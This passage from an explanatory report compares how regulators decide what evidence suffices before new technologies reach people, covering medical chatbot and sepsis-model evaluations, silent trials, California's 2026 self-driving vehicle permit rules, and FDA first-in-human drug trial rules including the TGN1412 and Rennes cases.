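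Neither the MedQA questions nor the simulated patients predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while its users scored below 20%. The simulated patients performed too well and too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care. They were also no more likely to name the right conditions in the scenarios where people did.

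All three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. A better model might prompt users to mention the stiff neck. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores would lead to better results with real users, and a regulator could not settle that with another benchmark. The participants were also not ill, so the experiment could not show how frightened people would behave.

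The study by Bean and colleagues showed that developers can test a chatbot on people without endangering patients. Participants received £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total, which is trivial compared with the cost of developing a medical chatbot. Bean and colleagues sensibly recommend testing with human users before any public release.

### Past patients

Developers of hospital software often test it on old records of patients whose outcomes are already known. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who had the disease than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The result carries over to new patients if the old records contain only what the program would have known at the time, and if the developer uses the definition of the disease that doctors care about.

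The Epic Sepsis Model failed on both counts. Epic is a large American supplier of medical-record software, and hundreds of hospitals used its model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that researchers there measured 0.63 on their own hospital's patients in 2021. In that study, according to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 67% of those cases. It raised alerts for 18% of patients, and only about one alert in eight was right.

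The Michigan team objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which do not reliably show when a patient became ill. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports a later study in which the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients received treatment or tests.

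According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would have reduced false alarms for doctors and nurses. But the model would also have missed more cases, and the AUROC does not depend on where a hospital sets the threshold. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and got an AUROC of 0.65, so Michigan was not an exception.

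Epic's own figures for the new version it released in 2022 have held up better. Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found 0.82 to 0.92 at four American health systems. But with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get very different results. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to check the model on its own patients.

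### Silent trials

A silent trial is a way to do that before the software affects anyone's care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a program that reads ultrasound images of children with swollen kidneys. Most such swelling goes away by itself, but some children need surgery, and the program is meant to predict which.

The team first trained the program on 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a portion of those data held back for testing. Then, from August to December 2020, doctors treated new patients as usual while separate researchers ran each child's images through the program and recorded its predictions, which the doctors never saw. Afterwards the researchers checked the predictions against which children had gone on to have surgery.

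The AUROC fell to 0.50. The program had marked every single kidney as needing surgery.

The new patients were younger than the original ones, and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. They retrained the program on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial, in which it scored about 0.91.

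No benchmark would have exposed this fault, because it lay in the connection between the program and the hospital's files. A silent trial uses the real patients, machines and paperwork, and its results carry over to live use as long as those stay the same. But it cannot show how doctors would react to the predictions. When the outcome is whether surgeons operated, as it was here, a silent trial also treats their decisions as the right answer, so this one could not have shown that the program was better than the surgeons.

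*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that includes the missing step of testing people as they use the system. The language-model system searches cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect system, was 0.92 for detecting current side effects in old notes. In a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes, it was 0.72 for current side effects, though on a broader set of labels. Seventeen research staff then reviewed notes with and without the system. With it, the median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds, and the staff agreed with each other much more often. Trained staff who checked the system's work evidently benefited more from it than the Oxford participants did from their chatbots.

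Hospitals run silent trials in very different ways. In *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers programs that predict when adult patients will deteriorate, the trials lasted from two weeks to ten months and averaged 4.4 months. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) announced a review that found no formal guidelines for silent trials anywhere. Some of the trials it reviewed used measures with no clinical value, and others reported the bare minimum, without details of how the program had performed in a clinical setting. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that methods varied and that good results on past data often did not last. Its search found only 18 eligible studies of any kind that tested or monitored clinical AI after its development.

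The Adelaide researchers lead an international project to write guidance, and would like silent trials to become mandatory. If a regulator required only "a silent trial" today, it could receive two weeks of results on a measure that no doctor uses. The regulator would need to specify at least the trial's length, the outcome measured and the number of patients who had the disease.

### Finding faults

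All these tests are better at showing that a system is bad than that it is good. A pass reassures a regulator only if the substitute was realistic and the tests covered everything that matters. A failure needs much less supporting evidence, because engineers can check whether that one case is real.

Rejection also takes little testing. Jiang and Yang rejected nine of their twelve landing controllers within 32 simulated landings each, including one with a success rate of nearly 90%. Under their rule, four unsafe landings in the first 30 are enough to reject a controller. A controller that only just met the standard would have about a 6% chance of doing that badly by luck, but wrongly rejecting it would only mean some delay and more simulated landings for its developer, while wrongly approving a bad controller could kill people.

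## What must be shown before a car drives itself on public roads?

In some places, a developer whose car has done well in simulation and on a closed course can put it on public roads after filing a few declarations. California requires much more. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and described them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) as the most comprehensive in the country. Some of the rules took effect immediately and others over the following months.

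A company that wants to run cars in California with nobody at the wheel now needs three permits, obtained in order. The first lets it test with a safety driver, the second lets it test without one, and the third lets it deploy the cars, meaning operate them outside a test programme. Under the old rules, a company could apply for deployment without having held a testing permit, according to Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*.

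The minimums below count only miles on public roads in automated mode.

| Permit | Light vehicles | Low-speed vehicles | Heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | none | none | none |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 10,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver |
| Driverless deployment | 50,000 more without a driver | 10,000 more without a driver | 500,000 more without a driver |

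Heavy vehicles are those rated at 10,001 pounds or more, mostly goods trucks. California did not allow them to drive themselves until April. Low-speed vehicles are typically shuttles for places such as campuses and business parks.

### Before the first public mile

For a first permit, the California DMV's testing regulations require a company to test its cars under controlled conditions that simulate each operational design domain. Waymo affirmed on its 2018 form that it had done this. The first permit requires no miles on public roads, because a new company has no record there. The regulations set no duration or pass mark for the controlled tests, and the company decides whether its cars did well enough.

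At this stage the safety driver is the public's main protection, and the rules for safety drivers are much more specific. They must have held a licence for the past three years with no more than one violation point. They must not have been at fault in a crash that injured anyone, and they must have no drink-driving conviction from the past ten years. The company must train them in defensive driving, including how to recover from hazardous situations, and in the system's limits.

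A safety driver with a good driving record may still not pay attention. Federal investigators found that the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash had been looking at her phone. California's rules require safety drivers either to be aware of what the car and the traffic are doing or to actively monitor the car and be ready to take over. But the sections on drivers' qualifications and training do not require a camera or any other way to check that drivers do this.

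The company also shows that it can pay $5 million in damages. It pays a $3,600 fee, which covers up to ten vehicles and twenty drivers. It lists every test vehicle with its software version. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that this will help officials trace a risk to a particular version.

The DMV has ten business days to tell an applicant whether its application is complete. It then reviews the substance of the application, with no stated deadline. If the DMV finds a deficiency, it must give the applicant a reasonable time to correct it before rejecting the application.

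### What the safety case has to describe

The biggest change at the first stage is that applicants must now describe their safety case, and again for driverless testing and for deployment. The safety case must show that engineering work has ensured the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of an accident, injury or death.

The evidence has to cover five areas. Functional safety concerns what happens when a part such as a sensor or a brake fails. "Safety of the intended function" concerns a car whose parts all work as designed but whose design is inadequate, for instance because the software mistakes a cyclist at dusk for a road sign. The other three areas are artificial intelligence safety, cybersecurity and operational safety, which includes maintenance.

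The regulations then list fourteen elements that the description must address, some of them in detail. For example, the company must describe its testing and what it does about failed tests. The regulations suggest, but do not require, that it also explain how the tests cover unsafe situations it has not yet discovered. The company must give examples of safety incidents it has detected and what it did about them. If remote staff help the cars, it must give the average and longest connection delays and describe how it tested that the operation could cope with them.

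Four of the elements apply only once the company wants to remove the safety driver or deploy. They cover remote assistance, dealings with police and firefighters, misuse by passengers, and the operational design domain. Postponing the first three makes sense, but postponing the fourth is odd because the company must already have defined that domain to simulate it on a closed course.

California's DMV originally proposed a stricter version of this requirement. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department settled for a description of how the evidence supports the safety case after industry comments, because the full evidence can be "highly technical and voluminous". It also dropped wording that might have implied that companies had to comply with a particular standard, because no single standard covers automated driving. Companies can choose their own methods as long as they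 say which ones they used.

That is reasonable for a young technology, but it makes the review weaker than the term "safety case" suggests. An official can tell from a description whether the company has considered sensor failure. But the official has to ask for the test results, and have enough expertise to judge them, to know whether the company tested for it well. The DMV may bring in outside experts to help but does not have to.

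The regulations also set no numerical limit for "unreasonable risk." A company could argue that its car should crash no more often than an average human driver, or half as often, and the DMV would have to decide whether that was good enough.

### Removing the safety driver

An applicant for driverless testing must have driven the minimum distance with a safety driver "throughout the operational design domain". A company that wants to operate at night and in rain therefore cannot drive all its test miles in dry daylight. For trucks, the miles must also cover all the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Neither rule specifies how to divide the miles, so 49,000 in daylight and 1,000 at night might be enough.

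The company then files four kinds of data:

- the miles each vehicle has driven in automated mode
- every system failure in the past year, with a full description of what contributed to it
- copies of the past year's crash reports to the federal road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)
- the past year's hard-braking events

A system failure here means a malfunction or degradation that stops the automated system from driving reliably. The department requires a report only when the safety driver takes over because of such a failure. This requirement is much narrower than the disengagement reporting it replaced.

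The remaining requirements mostly concern what happens when nobody is in the car to deal with a problem. The company must keep a communication link with each vehicle and explain what the car does if the link fails. It must also show how the car would bring itself to a controlled stop after a breakdown. Emergency services must be able to reach someone within 30 seconds who knows the car's situation, and the company must give them a plan for approaching the car, moving it and freeing its passengers.

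The company certifies many of these points itself. If a certification were false, the DMV would have grounds to act later, but that would not protect people who encountered the car in the meantime.

### Where the mileage figures came from

The DMV says it based the 50,000-mile figure for light vehicles on the mileage that earlier successful applicants had filed, and the 500,000-mile figure for trucks on fleet testing elsewhere. Neither figure comes from a calculation of the miles needed to show a given level of safety.

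A figure chosen this way reflects how far companies had usually driven by the time they wanted to remove the driver and the DMV agreed. It is not evidence that a car with 20,000 miles would have been more dangerous, because no cars with so few miles had been driving alone, so there is no record to compare. A typical serious applicant will also pass easily, since Waymo, for example, had a hundred times the new minimum when it applied in 2018.

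A higher figure for trucks still makes sense, because trucks spend much of their time on motorways, where a vehicle can go a long way without meeting anything difficult, and a loaded truck does far more damage when it crashes. But these reasons do not justify choosing 500,000 over 300,000 or 2 million.

Fifty thousand miles is a little less than an average American drives in four years. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in 50 days, and a hundred cars would cover it in five. The minimum is a small expense for a well-funded company, and it would mainly delay a newcomer that wanted to go almost directly from closed-course testing to driving with no one in the driver's seat.

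### What the miles can establish

Test miles are most informative about problems that happen often. A car that has a system failure about once every 2,000 miles would have about 25 failures over 50,000 miles. From those 25, an analyst could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was between one per 1,400 miles and one per 3,100. That is precise enough to distinguish the car from one that fails every 500 miles. The recorded causes might also show that most of the failures came from a single faulty sensor.

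Even with a clean record, 50,000 miles is far too short a distance to show how often a car injures people, and California does not require a clean record. A car that had injured two people in that distance would still have met the minimum. The crashes would be in the file, and the DMV would have to decide whether they were a reason to refuse.

The safety driver makes the record harder to interpret, and so does counting only automated miles. If the driver takes over at every set of roadworks, those stretches are left out of the total. The car could then reach 50,000 miles with hardly any experience of roadworks, and a reviewer could not tell this from the total alone.

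Despite these limits, the requirement gives the DMV data from the places where the car will drive alone, and it gives the company time to find the car's most common faults while someone can still take the wheel. But passing 50,000 miles is not enough to call a car "proven."

### Deployment

Miles driven under a driverless testing permit are better evidence than supervised miles, because no human is aboard to take over. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company applying to deploy driverless cars to have driven 50,000 such miles, in addition to its supervised miles. For driverless trucks, the combined total is at least a million miles.

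The company again submits a description of its safety case, along with its mileage, crash reports and hard-braking events. It also reports every "immobilization", in which a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so someone has to fetch it or drive it away. Immobilizations rarely injure anybody, but a stranded car can hold up an ambulance. They are likely to be much more common than injuries, so 50,000 miles may be enough to show whether a company has a serious problem with them.

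Finally, the company certifies that it has tested the vehicles and "is satisfied, based on the results", that they are safe to deploy. The old self-certification therefore remains, but the company must now submit much more documentation with it.

### What the department can do beyond the minimums

The DMV can refuse a testing permit even to a company that meets every minimum requirement, if it decides that the vehicles would pose an unreasonable risk or because of something the company or its staff did or failed to do. It can also ask for any further information it thinks necessary to assess safety.

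Once cars are on the road, the department can limit the size of a fleet or restrict where, how fast and in what weather it drives. The November 2026 ban on Waymo's cars using freeways was one such restriction. A regulator that can bar cars from one type of road can be less cautious at the start than one that can only approve a fleet or shut it down.

Once a company meets the mileage rule, it may apply, and officials then have to decide whether 25 system failures are too many. The regulations set no maximum for failures, crashes or immobilisations. Two companies with similar records could therefore get different decisions, and neither could predict its own from the published rules. A stated maximum would make decisions more predictable, but it would also give companies a strong reason to classify failures as something else.

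### Carrying passengers

A robotaxi company must also satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses private passenger transport and issues its own permits for self-driving services. Inside Global Tech notes that the DMV's new rules don't change those requirements.

A company with a DMV testing permit may carry members of the public but may not charge them. The commission similarly created pilot permits for free rides in 2018 and added deployment permits for paid rides in 2020, each with or without a safety driver. It required applicants for paid service to submit a passenger safety plan covering problems that never appear in crash statistics, such as what a passenger should do if a hostile stranger blocks the car. Uber and Nuro's plan to carry the public in early 2027 depends on both the commission and the DMV.

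In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire department had complained that driverless cars were getting in the way of its crews. John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted in favour, acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers. The approval rested partly on a belief in what the technology might achieve rather than on prior evidence.

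### Objections from the industry and the Teamsters

The DMV published its first draft in April 2025 and revised it twice after public comment. Companies objected mainly to paperwork, and the department often gave way. It had wanted companies to explain what caused every hard-braking event, but now requires them only to report the events, because working out the causes takes so much manual effort. It had also wanted truck companies to submit every route they would use, but dropped that requirement when they said the list would be hard to maintain as fleets grew.

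The drawback of the concession on braking is that a hard stop for a child and one for a plastic bag look much the same in a spreadsheet, though only the first is reassuring. The DMV replies that it can still investigate any incident by requesting information, but officials would first have to notice which stops to ask about.

The DMV kept the rule that bars driverless trucks from roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less unless they are on a direct route to places like depots and fuelling stations. It cited the complexity of residential streets and school zones. The DMV also kept its right to show safety cases to outside experts, and answered worries about trade secrets by pointing out that contracts bind those experts to confidentiality.

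Truck developers had reason to accept the outcome. Many California companies had been testing their largest trucks in states such as Texas because they could not legally do so at home, according to Carrier Atlas. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the developer Kodiak said the rules gave it clarity while keeping oversight.

The Teamsters, the union that represents many American truck drivers, backed a bill that would have kept a trained human in every heavy self-driving truck. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2023, saying the DMV already had the authority to regulate such trucks (Mishra, 2026). The rules that followed require a human aboard, but only for the first 500,000 miles.

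More miles are unlikely to settle that dispute, because the union is concerned about jobs as well as crashes, and a perfect safety record would make the threat to jobs worse. On safety alone, though, its case for requiring a human aboard is much stronger for the first driverless trucks than it would be for a fleet that had driven 100 million miles without incident.

### States that take the company's word

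Carrier Atlas describes California's approach as more prescriptive than those of at least 26 other states that have embraced self-driving tests. In Arizona, for example, before running a car with no human driver, a company files a plan for how police should deal with the car and a written statement that the car complies with federal law, can obey traffic laws, can bring itself to a safe stop if the system fails, and is registered and insured. Arizona law sets no minimum mileage and requires no safety case.

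Texas long required no permit. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to obtain authorisation before they operate driverless vehicles commercially, but the application still consists largely of similar statements by the company. The main new protection is that the state can suspend or restrict a company's authorisation if its vehicles endanger the public.

With self-certification of this kind, most of the scrutiny comes after the cars are on the road. That works tolerably well for a company like Waymo, which has years of data and a lot to lose from a bad crash, but much less well for a struggling start-up that has to show investors a driverless car by the end of the quarter.

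California also benefits from looser rules in other states. Its minimum test mileage for trucks draws on testing done elsewhere, and truck companies can count some out-of-state miles towards it. People on Texan highways have therefore borne part of the risk of producing the evidence that California now requires.

The federal government has traditionally left this decision to the states. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, not how well software drives. NHTSA collects crash reports and can order recalls, but it mostly acts once vehicles are in use. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 is meant to speed up deployment by setting federal safety standards for automated vehicles and strengthening NHTSA's authority. It was still a proposal when CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* described it.

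### Britain and China

Britain relies on officials' judgement and sets no minimum mileage. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers grant permits for automated passenger services, including trials. A permit can last up to five years and carry conditions. If a service resembles a taxi, the local licensing authority must consent, which gives a city a veto that San Francisco lacked in 2023. Ministers must also consider whether a service would help people learn how to design such transport for older and disabled passengers, an unusual requirement because it concerns what the public will learn from a trial as well as how safe it is.

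For cars that go beyond pilots, the Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a target that California's rules lack. This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It is also harder to measure, because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers.

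China's national rules of 2021 required a vehicle to pass tests by an independent body in a closed area before it went on public roads, whereas California lets the company judge its own vehicle. To move from road testing to trial services with passengers or goods, the vehicle then had to complete 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of testing on the roads concerned without breaking any traffic laws or causing a crash.

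The Chinese threshold was clear but very low. A thousand kilometres is about 620 miles, one-eightieth of California's figure. By the rule of three, a crash-free record of that length rules out only cars that cause a crash more often than about once every 200 miles. Almost any car fit to leave the test track would pass, especially with a safety driver aboard, so most of the useful evidence had to come from the earlier independent tests.

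## What must be shown before a drug or medical device is tried on people?

Before its first trial, a new drug has no record in people, just as a new self-driving car has no record on public roads. Drug regulators have one advantage, because the first volunteer can take a very small dose.

In the United States, the sponsor (whoever is responsible for the trial, usually a drug company) must first file an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The rules are in *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The details below follow the June 2026 text.

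### What the sponsor files

The most important part of the application covers pharmacology and toxicology. The sponsor describes what the drug does in animals or in laboratory tests on cells, how the body absorbs and removes it, and what damage it causes at high doses. For each toxicology study used mainly to support the trial's safety, the sponsor must supply a full table of the data so that FDA's reviewers can check the study's conclusions. By contrast, California asks self-driving car companies only to describe their evidence. The drug sponsor must also identify the people who evaluated the results and concluded that the trial was reasonably safe to begin.

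A manufacturing section shows that each dose will contain what it should. The protocol, or trial plan, gives the number of participants, the reasons for excluding people, the doses and how participants will be monitored. For a first trial, the protocol can be an outline, but it must detail anything on which safety depends, such as checks of blood chemistry. The sponsor also reports any earlier use of the drug in people. If any country has withdrawn the drug over safety or effectiveness, the sponsor must name the country and give the reason.

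The regulations set no minimum number of test animals and no threshold that results must meet. How much the sponsor must submit depends on how novel the drug is, how much is already known about it, the suspected risks and the stage of testing. In practice, the FDA judges each application case by case.

### Thirty days and an ethics board

The trial may begin 30 days after FDA receives the application unless the agency orders a clinical hold, which stops it. FDA can order a hold if the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors running it are unqualified, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risks. Because the trial can go ahead if FDA does nothing, the agency has to read the application promptly, and the sponsor knows when it will have an answer, whereas an applicant to California's DMV does not.

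An institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on human subjects, must also approve each study and keep reviewing it. Participants must give informed consent, with narrow exceptions.

The sponsor may not promote the drug as safe or effective while it is under investigation. The sponsor also needs the FDA's permission to charge participants, and can recover only its direct costs. These rules make it harder to pass off an early product launch as a trial.

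### Calculating the first dose

The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005) gives a standard method for setting that dose in healthy adult volunteers. The method starts from the highest dose that caused no significant increase in adverse effects in animals, which might be 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats.

A person should not take the same amount per kilogram, because small animals generally tolerate more of a drug for their weight than large ones do. Toxic doses match better across species when researchers measure them per square metre of body surface. FDA's conversion factors are 6 for a rat and 37 for an adult human, so the equivalent human dose is

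50 × 6/37 ≈ 8.1 mg/kg

The sponsor then divides by a safety factor, normally 10:

8.1 / 10 ≈ 0.8 mg/kg

A volunteer weighing 60 kilograms would therefore start on no more than about 49 milligrams.

Sponsors usually test at least two species, and by default they use whichever gives the lowest human dose. If dogs tolerated only 10 mg/kg, their factor of 20 would give an equivalent human dose of 5.4 mg/kg, and the maximum starting dose would fall to about 0.5 mg/kg.

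Neither number in this calculation is exact. The body-surface rule comes largely from studies of cancer drugs published in 1966 and 1970. Later analyses of the same drugs found that a slightly different formula fitted better, but the FDA kept the old one because it gives lower starting doses. For a 250-gram rat, the newer formula gives an equivalent human dose of about 13 mg/kg instead of 8.

The safety factor of 10 is a convention. It allows for the fact that people may be more sensitive than animals, and for harms that animals cannot report, such as headaches. FDA recommends a larger factor if the damage is irreversible or comes without warning, if nobody has tried a drug against the same biological target in people, or if the animals are a poor model. The agency leaves the size of the increase to the sponsor's judgement.

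FDA also suggests comparing the result with the dose at which the drug begins to act. With some drugs, including many antibodies, the danger is that the intended effect will be too strong, so a dose that looks non-toxic in animals is a poor guide to what is safe in people.

### Three phases

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials, which may overlap. The last column of this table shows how common a side effect could still be, at 95% confidence, if no one in the trial had it. It applies the rule of three to trials of 80, 300 and 3,000 people.

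| Phase | Usual number of people | What researchers want to learn | Side effect that could go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 | How the body handles the drug, and side effects as the dose rises | 1 person in 27 |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Whether it works in patients, and its common short-term side effects | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | 1 in 1,000 |

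Even the phase 1 figure is too optimistic, because most of the 80 people take less than the highest dose. If a side effect appears only at that dose, only six people might have taken enough to experience it.

To move to phase 2, researchers need to know enough about how the drug behaves in the body to design a sound trial. Phase 3 can begin once there is preliminary evidence that the drug works. The regulations set no numerical threshold for either. From phase 2 onwards, FDA can also stop a trial whose design is clearly too poor to meet its objectives, because it would put people at risk without producing useful knowledge.

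Once an application is in effect, a sponsor can start a further trial, including one in a new phase, as soon as it has sent the protocol to FDA and the ethics board has approved it. There is no new 30-day wait, though FDA can still intervene. By contrast, a self-driving car company in California needs a new permit before it removes the safety driver.

### Raising the dose

FDA's starting-dose method does not cover how quickly to raise the dose. Cancer researchers have traditionally used a rule known as 3+3. They give three patients the same dose and watch for side effects that the protocol defines as too severe. If none of the three has one, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers raise it only if none of those three has such a side effect. If two or more patients at any dose do, the researchers stop raising the dose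 and usually settle on a lower one.

If each patient has a probability *q* of a severe side effect, the chance of moving up is

(1 − *q*)³ + 3*q*(1 − *q*)² × (1 − *q*)³

| True rate of severe side effects | Chance that the trial moves to a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

A dose that severely harms half of all patients would therefore pass about one time in six. Patients with advanced cancer may accept that risk because they have few alternatives. The same rule would be unacceptable for healthy volunteers, who gain nothing medically from taking part. Newer designs use a statistical model to combine results from all the doses, so they depend less on chance results in three patients.

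### How well early evidence predicts success

Using data from 2011 to 2020, the trade association BIO and two research firms estimated in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021) that 7.9% of drugs entering phase 1 in the United States eventually won approval. About 52% of drugs moved from phase 1 to phase 2, 29% from phase 2 to phase 3, and 58% from phase 3 to an application for approval, and 91% of applications succeeded. In 2019, Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo, who were linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated an overall approval rate of 13.8% using a different method and older data.

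By either estimate, most drugs that looked promising in the laboratory fail in people. Many did not work well enough, and companies dropped others for commercial reasons, so the failure rate does not mean that most were dangerous. The biggest drop is at phase 2, when researchers usually get their first good evidence of whether a drug helps patients. Animal studies are evidently much better at showing that a small trial is reasonably safe to start than at predicting whether the drug will work. A regulator should expect tests with simulated patients and on closed courses to have the same limitation, and should not treat permission to start a trial as a forecast of its result.

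### TGN1412

On 13 March 2006, six healthy men received an antibody called TGN1412 at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London. TeGenero, the drug's German developer, hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Within about 90 minutes, the men's immune systems had begun releasing large amounts of inflammatory chemicals. All six went into intensive care with failing organs. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

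The men received 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the dose monkeys had tolerated. That was very cautious by the standard calculation. FDA's method converts doses of large proteins such as antibodies by weight alone. Given the monkeys' 50 mg/kg, it would have allowed a starting dose of 5 mg/kg, fifty times what the men received.

The calculation failed because the monkeys were the wrong substitute for humans. TGN1412 activates immune cells through the CD28 receptor. British government scientists later found that one important group of these cells carries CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys used for testing. A larger safety factor would have helped only by luck, since the monkey result contained almost no information about this danger.

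A better clue was how much of the receptor the drug would occupy. At its simplest, that share is

*C* / (*C* + *K*)

where *C* is the concentration of the drug in the blood and *K* is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors. The men's dose gave a *C* of about 19 nanomoles per litre, and *K* was about 1.9, so the drug would have occupied about 90% of the receptors immediately. A dose of roughly 0.001 mg/kg would have occupied about 10%.

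A British government expert group led by the scientist Gordon Duff recommended that trials of such drugs start instead at the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people, which regulators call the minimum anticipated biological effect level. The group also recommended treating one volunteer first and watching for a reaction before treating the next. In London the staff had dosed the men about ten minutes apart. If they had waited a few hours after the first, five of the six would almost certainly have escaped injury. The European Medicines Agency adopted both recommendations in a 2007 guideline.

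FDA had warned about several of these problems in its 2005 guidance, which listed new biological targets and animals of limited use as models among the reasons for a larger safety factor. But the guidance was not binding, and a sponsor could follow its arithmetic and still give its warnings too little weight.

### Rennes

Ten years later, a trial in Rennes, France, went wrong at a later step. The drug, BIA 10-2474, came from the Portuguese company Bial and blocked an enzyme involved in pain. Some volunteers had already taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams, and others up to 20 milligrams a day for ten days, without serious harm. In January 2016 the next group began taking 50 milligrams a day.

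After the fifth dose, one man fell ill and went to hospital. The staff gave the other volunteers in his group their next dose the following morning. He died, and several of the others developed neurological symptoms.

A cautious first dose could not have prevented these injuries, which came only after the dose had risen well above the starting level. The absence of injuries at 20 milligrams was also weak evidence that 50 would be safe, because only a handful of people had taken each dose and the drug could build up or start to affect other parts of the body at the higher level. A committee convened by the French medicines agency thought the drug had probably acted on something other than its intended target. It criticised the jump from 20 to 50 milligrams because much smaller doses already blocked the enzyme almost completely, so most of the extra drug could add risk but little benefit.

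The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline in 2017 and it now covers repeated doses as well as first ones. Sponsors should decide in advance the maximum dose, what would make them stop, and what data they will review before each increase. They should also consider the dose at which the drug fully blocks its target. These rules are useful for any staged trial. The Rennes trial had stages, but when a man was in hospital, the staff continued without waiting to learn what was wrong with him, even though his illness was the most important result so far.

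### Moving away from animal tests

The TGN1412 case is a good argument for testing drugs on human cells, but such tests can miss a dangerous reaction if they do not resemble what happens in the body. After the accident, British scientists reproduced the immune reaction in human blood cells by fixing the drug, an antibody, to a surface. A standard test with the drug in solution had not produced the reaction.

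Congress removed the legal requirement for animal tests in 2022, and in April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase them out for antibodies and some other drugs. In May 2026 the FDA proposed simpler safety testing for certain cancer drugs, and in June it proposed a way for developers of cell and gene therapies to reuse earlier findings. It has also drafted guidance on using computer models of the body to choose a first dose, mainly for drugs that should start at the minimum anticipated biological effect level.

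In September 2026 FDA issued a rule replacing references to animal testing in its regulations with the broader term "nonclinical". The agency says this leaves its standards of evidence unchanged. If significant objections force it to withdraw the rule, it will use an ordinary proposed rule instead. The change may have little practical effect, because the regulations already accepted laboratory studies without animals. A sponsor still has to convince FDA that its evidence is adequate. A computer model of the liver, for example, needs to be checked against real livers, just as a traffic simulator needs to be checked against real traffic.

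FDA also thinks that many sponsors submit more data than a first trial needs. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, a senior official, attributes this to unclear guidance and fear of a clinical hold. He says phase 1 trials can take two years in the United States but nine months in China. The agency estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by sending only the manufacturing data appropriate to phase 1.

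In September 2026 the agency opened a pilot programme in which universities, contract research companies and other outside institutions help sponsors prepare first applications. FDA (2026) says its reviewers will look at each part as it is ready, before the 30-day period begins, so that sponsors can fix problems early. The National Center for Health Research's *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026) opposed the plan as first proposed, although it said such partnerships could improve applications. MRCT Center's *Public Comments submitted to FDA* (2026) supported the aim but warned about possible conflicts of interest. That worry seems justified, because an institution that has spent months helping to write an application cannot easily judge it impartially. The arrangement is safe enough if the outside institutions only advise and FDA still reads the data.

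### Medical devices

Medical devices range from tongue depressors to heart valves, so the rules for trying them on people depend much more on risk than the rules for drugs do. eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980) contains these rules, described here as of July 2026.

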